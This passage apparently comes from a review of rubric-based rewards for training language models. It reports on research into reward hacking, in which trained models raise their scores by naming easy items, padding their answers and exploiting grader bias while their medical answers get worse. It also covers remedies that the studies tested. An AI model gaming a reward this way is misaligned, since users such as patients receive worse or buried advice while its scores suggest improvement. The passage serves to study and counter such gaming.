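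GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses expert judgement to test models rather than train them. Professionals from 44 occupations turned pieces of their own work into tasks, each with the necessary files and a finished product. Other professionals then compared a model's work with the human's without knowing which was which. These comparisons capture judgements that nobody wrote into a rubric, but they are far too slow to score the many thousands of attempts in a training run.

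### Higher scores and worse answers

Training on a rubric can make answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on medical questions with rubrics written by other models. Its score on HealthBench's full rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying advice to see a doctor in a long text.

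The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without saying anything about it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rephrasing changed it. When the reward is a weighted sum, a model can make up for a missing decision by adding things that are easy to say.

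Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar conflict using three leading models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, training made the answers about one point more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise. Judges without a rubric have biases too, so these figures can't replace a doctor's opinion.

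One likely cause is that listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way it can go wrong. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% went to checking facts or avoiding faults. HealthBench's physicians wrote somewhat better balanced rubrics, with 76.1% and 22.5% of the weight in these two categories.

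This doesn't happen in every subject. On writing tasks, two independent judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* almost always preferred the trained model's answers. The researchers can't fully explain the difference, but suggest that a model may work extra material into a story instead of adding it at the end.

### When the grader is wrong

Even a good rubric depends on the grader applying it correctly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the grader's score as

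$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the effect of the grader's biases, such as a liking for long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Over many answers the noise tends to cancel out. The bias doesn't, and a model can raise its reward by increasing $B$ without improving its answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how false credit from the grader grows during training. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied and counted those that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the share of false credits in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The pattern with GPT-4o-mini was the same when the model being trained was up to about four times as large.

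The graders made three kinds of error, each accounting for roughly a third of more than 53,000 cases. A grader might pass an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, read into an answer something it didn't say, or accept a related idea in place of the right one. The strong and weak graders made these errors in almost the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Splitting two-part criteria should therefore help with any grader.

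### What experts disagree about or leave out

Experts also disagree about the criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), specialists in finance and law wrote rubrics, and independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. This is reassuring, though it is easier to agree with a finished criterion than to think of the same one. The checks in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) are stricter because reviewers write their own rubric and grade the answer with it before they see the automatic one.

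In GDPval, professionals judging whole pieces of work agreed with one another about 71% of the time. A single rubric hides such disagreement, and a model trained on it learns the preferences of whoever wrote it. Some expert criteria are also badly written. Tkachenko and colleagues dropped the chemistry section of one benchmark because its criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

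People who write rubrics can leave out what they take for granted, just as the surgeons left out most of their decisions when teaching. The medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had no criterion against needless high-risk tests, so adding one to an answer didn't lower its score. Models wrote those rubrics, but a doctor could easily leave out the same rule because no colleague would need it.

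Mehta and colleagues try to prevent such gaps by having rubric writers read several model answers and restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. In their example, a user asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics. A rubric writer who took the request literally would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. Deliberately bad answers can also expose a missing criterion. In Tkachenko and colleagues' procedure, adding criteria based on such answers raised the average correlation with expert rubrics from 0.36 to 0.39, the largest gain from any single step in the first round.

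### How much the remedies help

One remedy is to group criteria and award points only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a medical answer has a 20% chance of including the right emergency advice, worth 5 points, and the model can always add a reminder to drink water, worth 3. If the criteria are scored separately, the reminder adds 3 points. If they are scored as a group worth 8 points, it adds 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 on average. With the reminder included, raising the chance of correct emergency advice from 20% to 100% adds 6.4 points under group scoring, compared with 4 under separate scoring. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combines such groups with "failure clauses", which cancel a whole group's points for a serious fault such as delaying urgent care.

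*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns reward every time.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger grader (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Change in the overall quality of medical answers after training, on a seven-point scale | −2.26 | −0.95 |
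| Groups with failure clauses (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Score on the physicians' consensus criteria (54.1 before training) | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall mark based on the whole rubric (same study) | Same score | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Shorter answers (same study) | Same score | 26.0 | 27.1 |
| Leaving out about half the criteria at random (Yang and colleagues) | A stronger grader's score for answers to research questions, late in training | 50.4 | 57.4 |

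The overall mark did as well as the groups and is much simpler, since the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one score. It was also the best way to use a rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. With either the overall mark or the groups, the medical model ended up scoring well below where it started on the physicians' criteria. A penalty for drifting from the original model restored the score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

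Stopping training early may help more than any of these remedies. In Yang and colleagues' experiment on research questions, the model trained without a remedy peaked at 67.5 on the stronger grader's scale after about 200 steps, then declined. That peak is ten points above the late score of the model trained with random omissions. The score from the grader used in training kept rising, so it did not reveal the decline. The stronger grader costs about twenty times as much per use, but the team needed it only every twenty steps.

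Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that takes fewer resources to compute. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks while the model is learning what the rubric describes. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' scores peaked.

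In some cases, a model may not need the rubric as a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained its medical model to imitate example answers released with the rubrics. The imitating model scored 66.3 on the physicians' consensus criteria, far above every version trained on rubric rewards, and roughly matched the best of those versions on the full HealthBench rubrics. However, imitation lowered its score on a medical multiple-choice exam from 65.2 to 59.5. Imitation also depends on good examples, since the model that copied expert answers in *Rubrics as Rewards* had the lowest score in the comparison.
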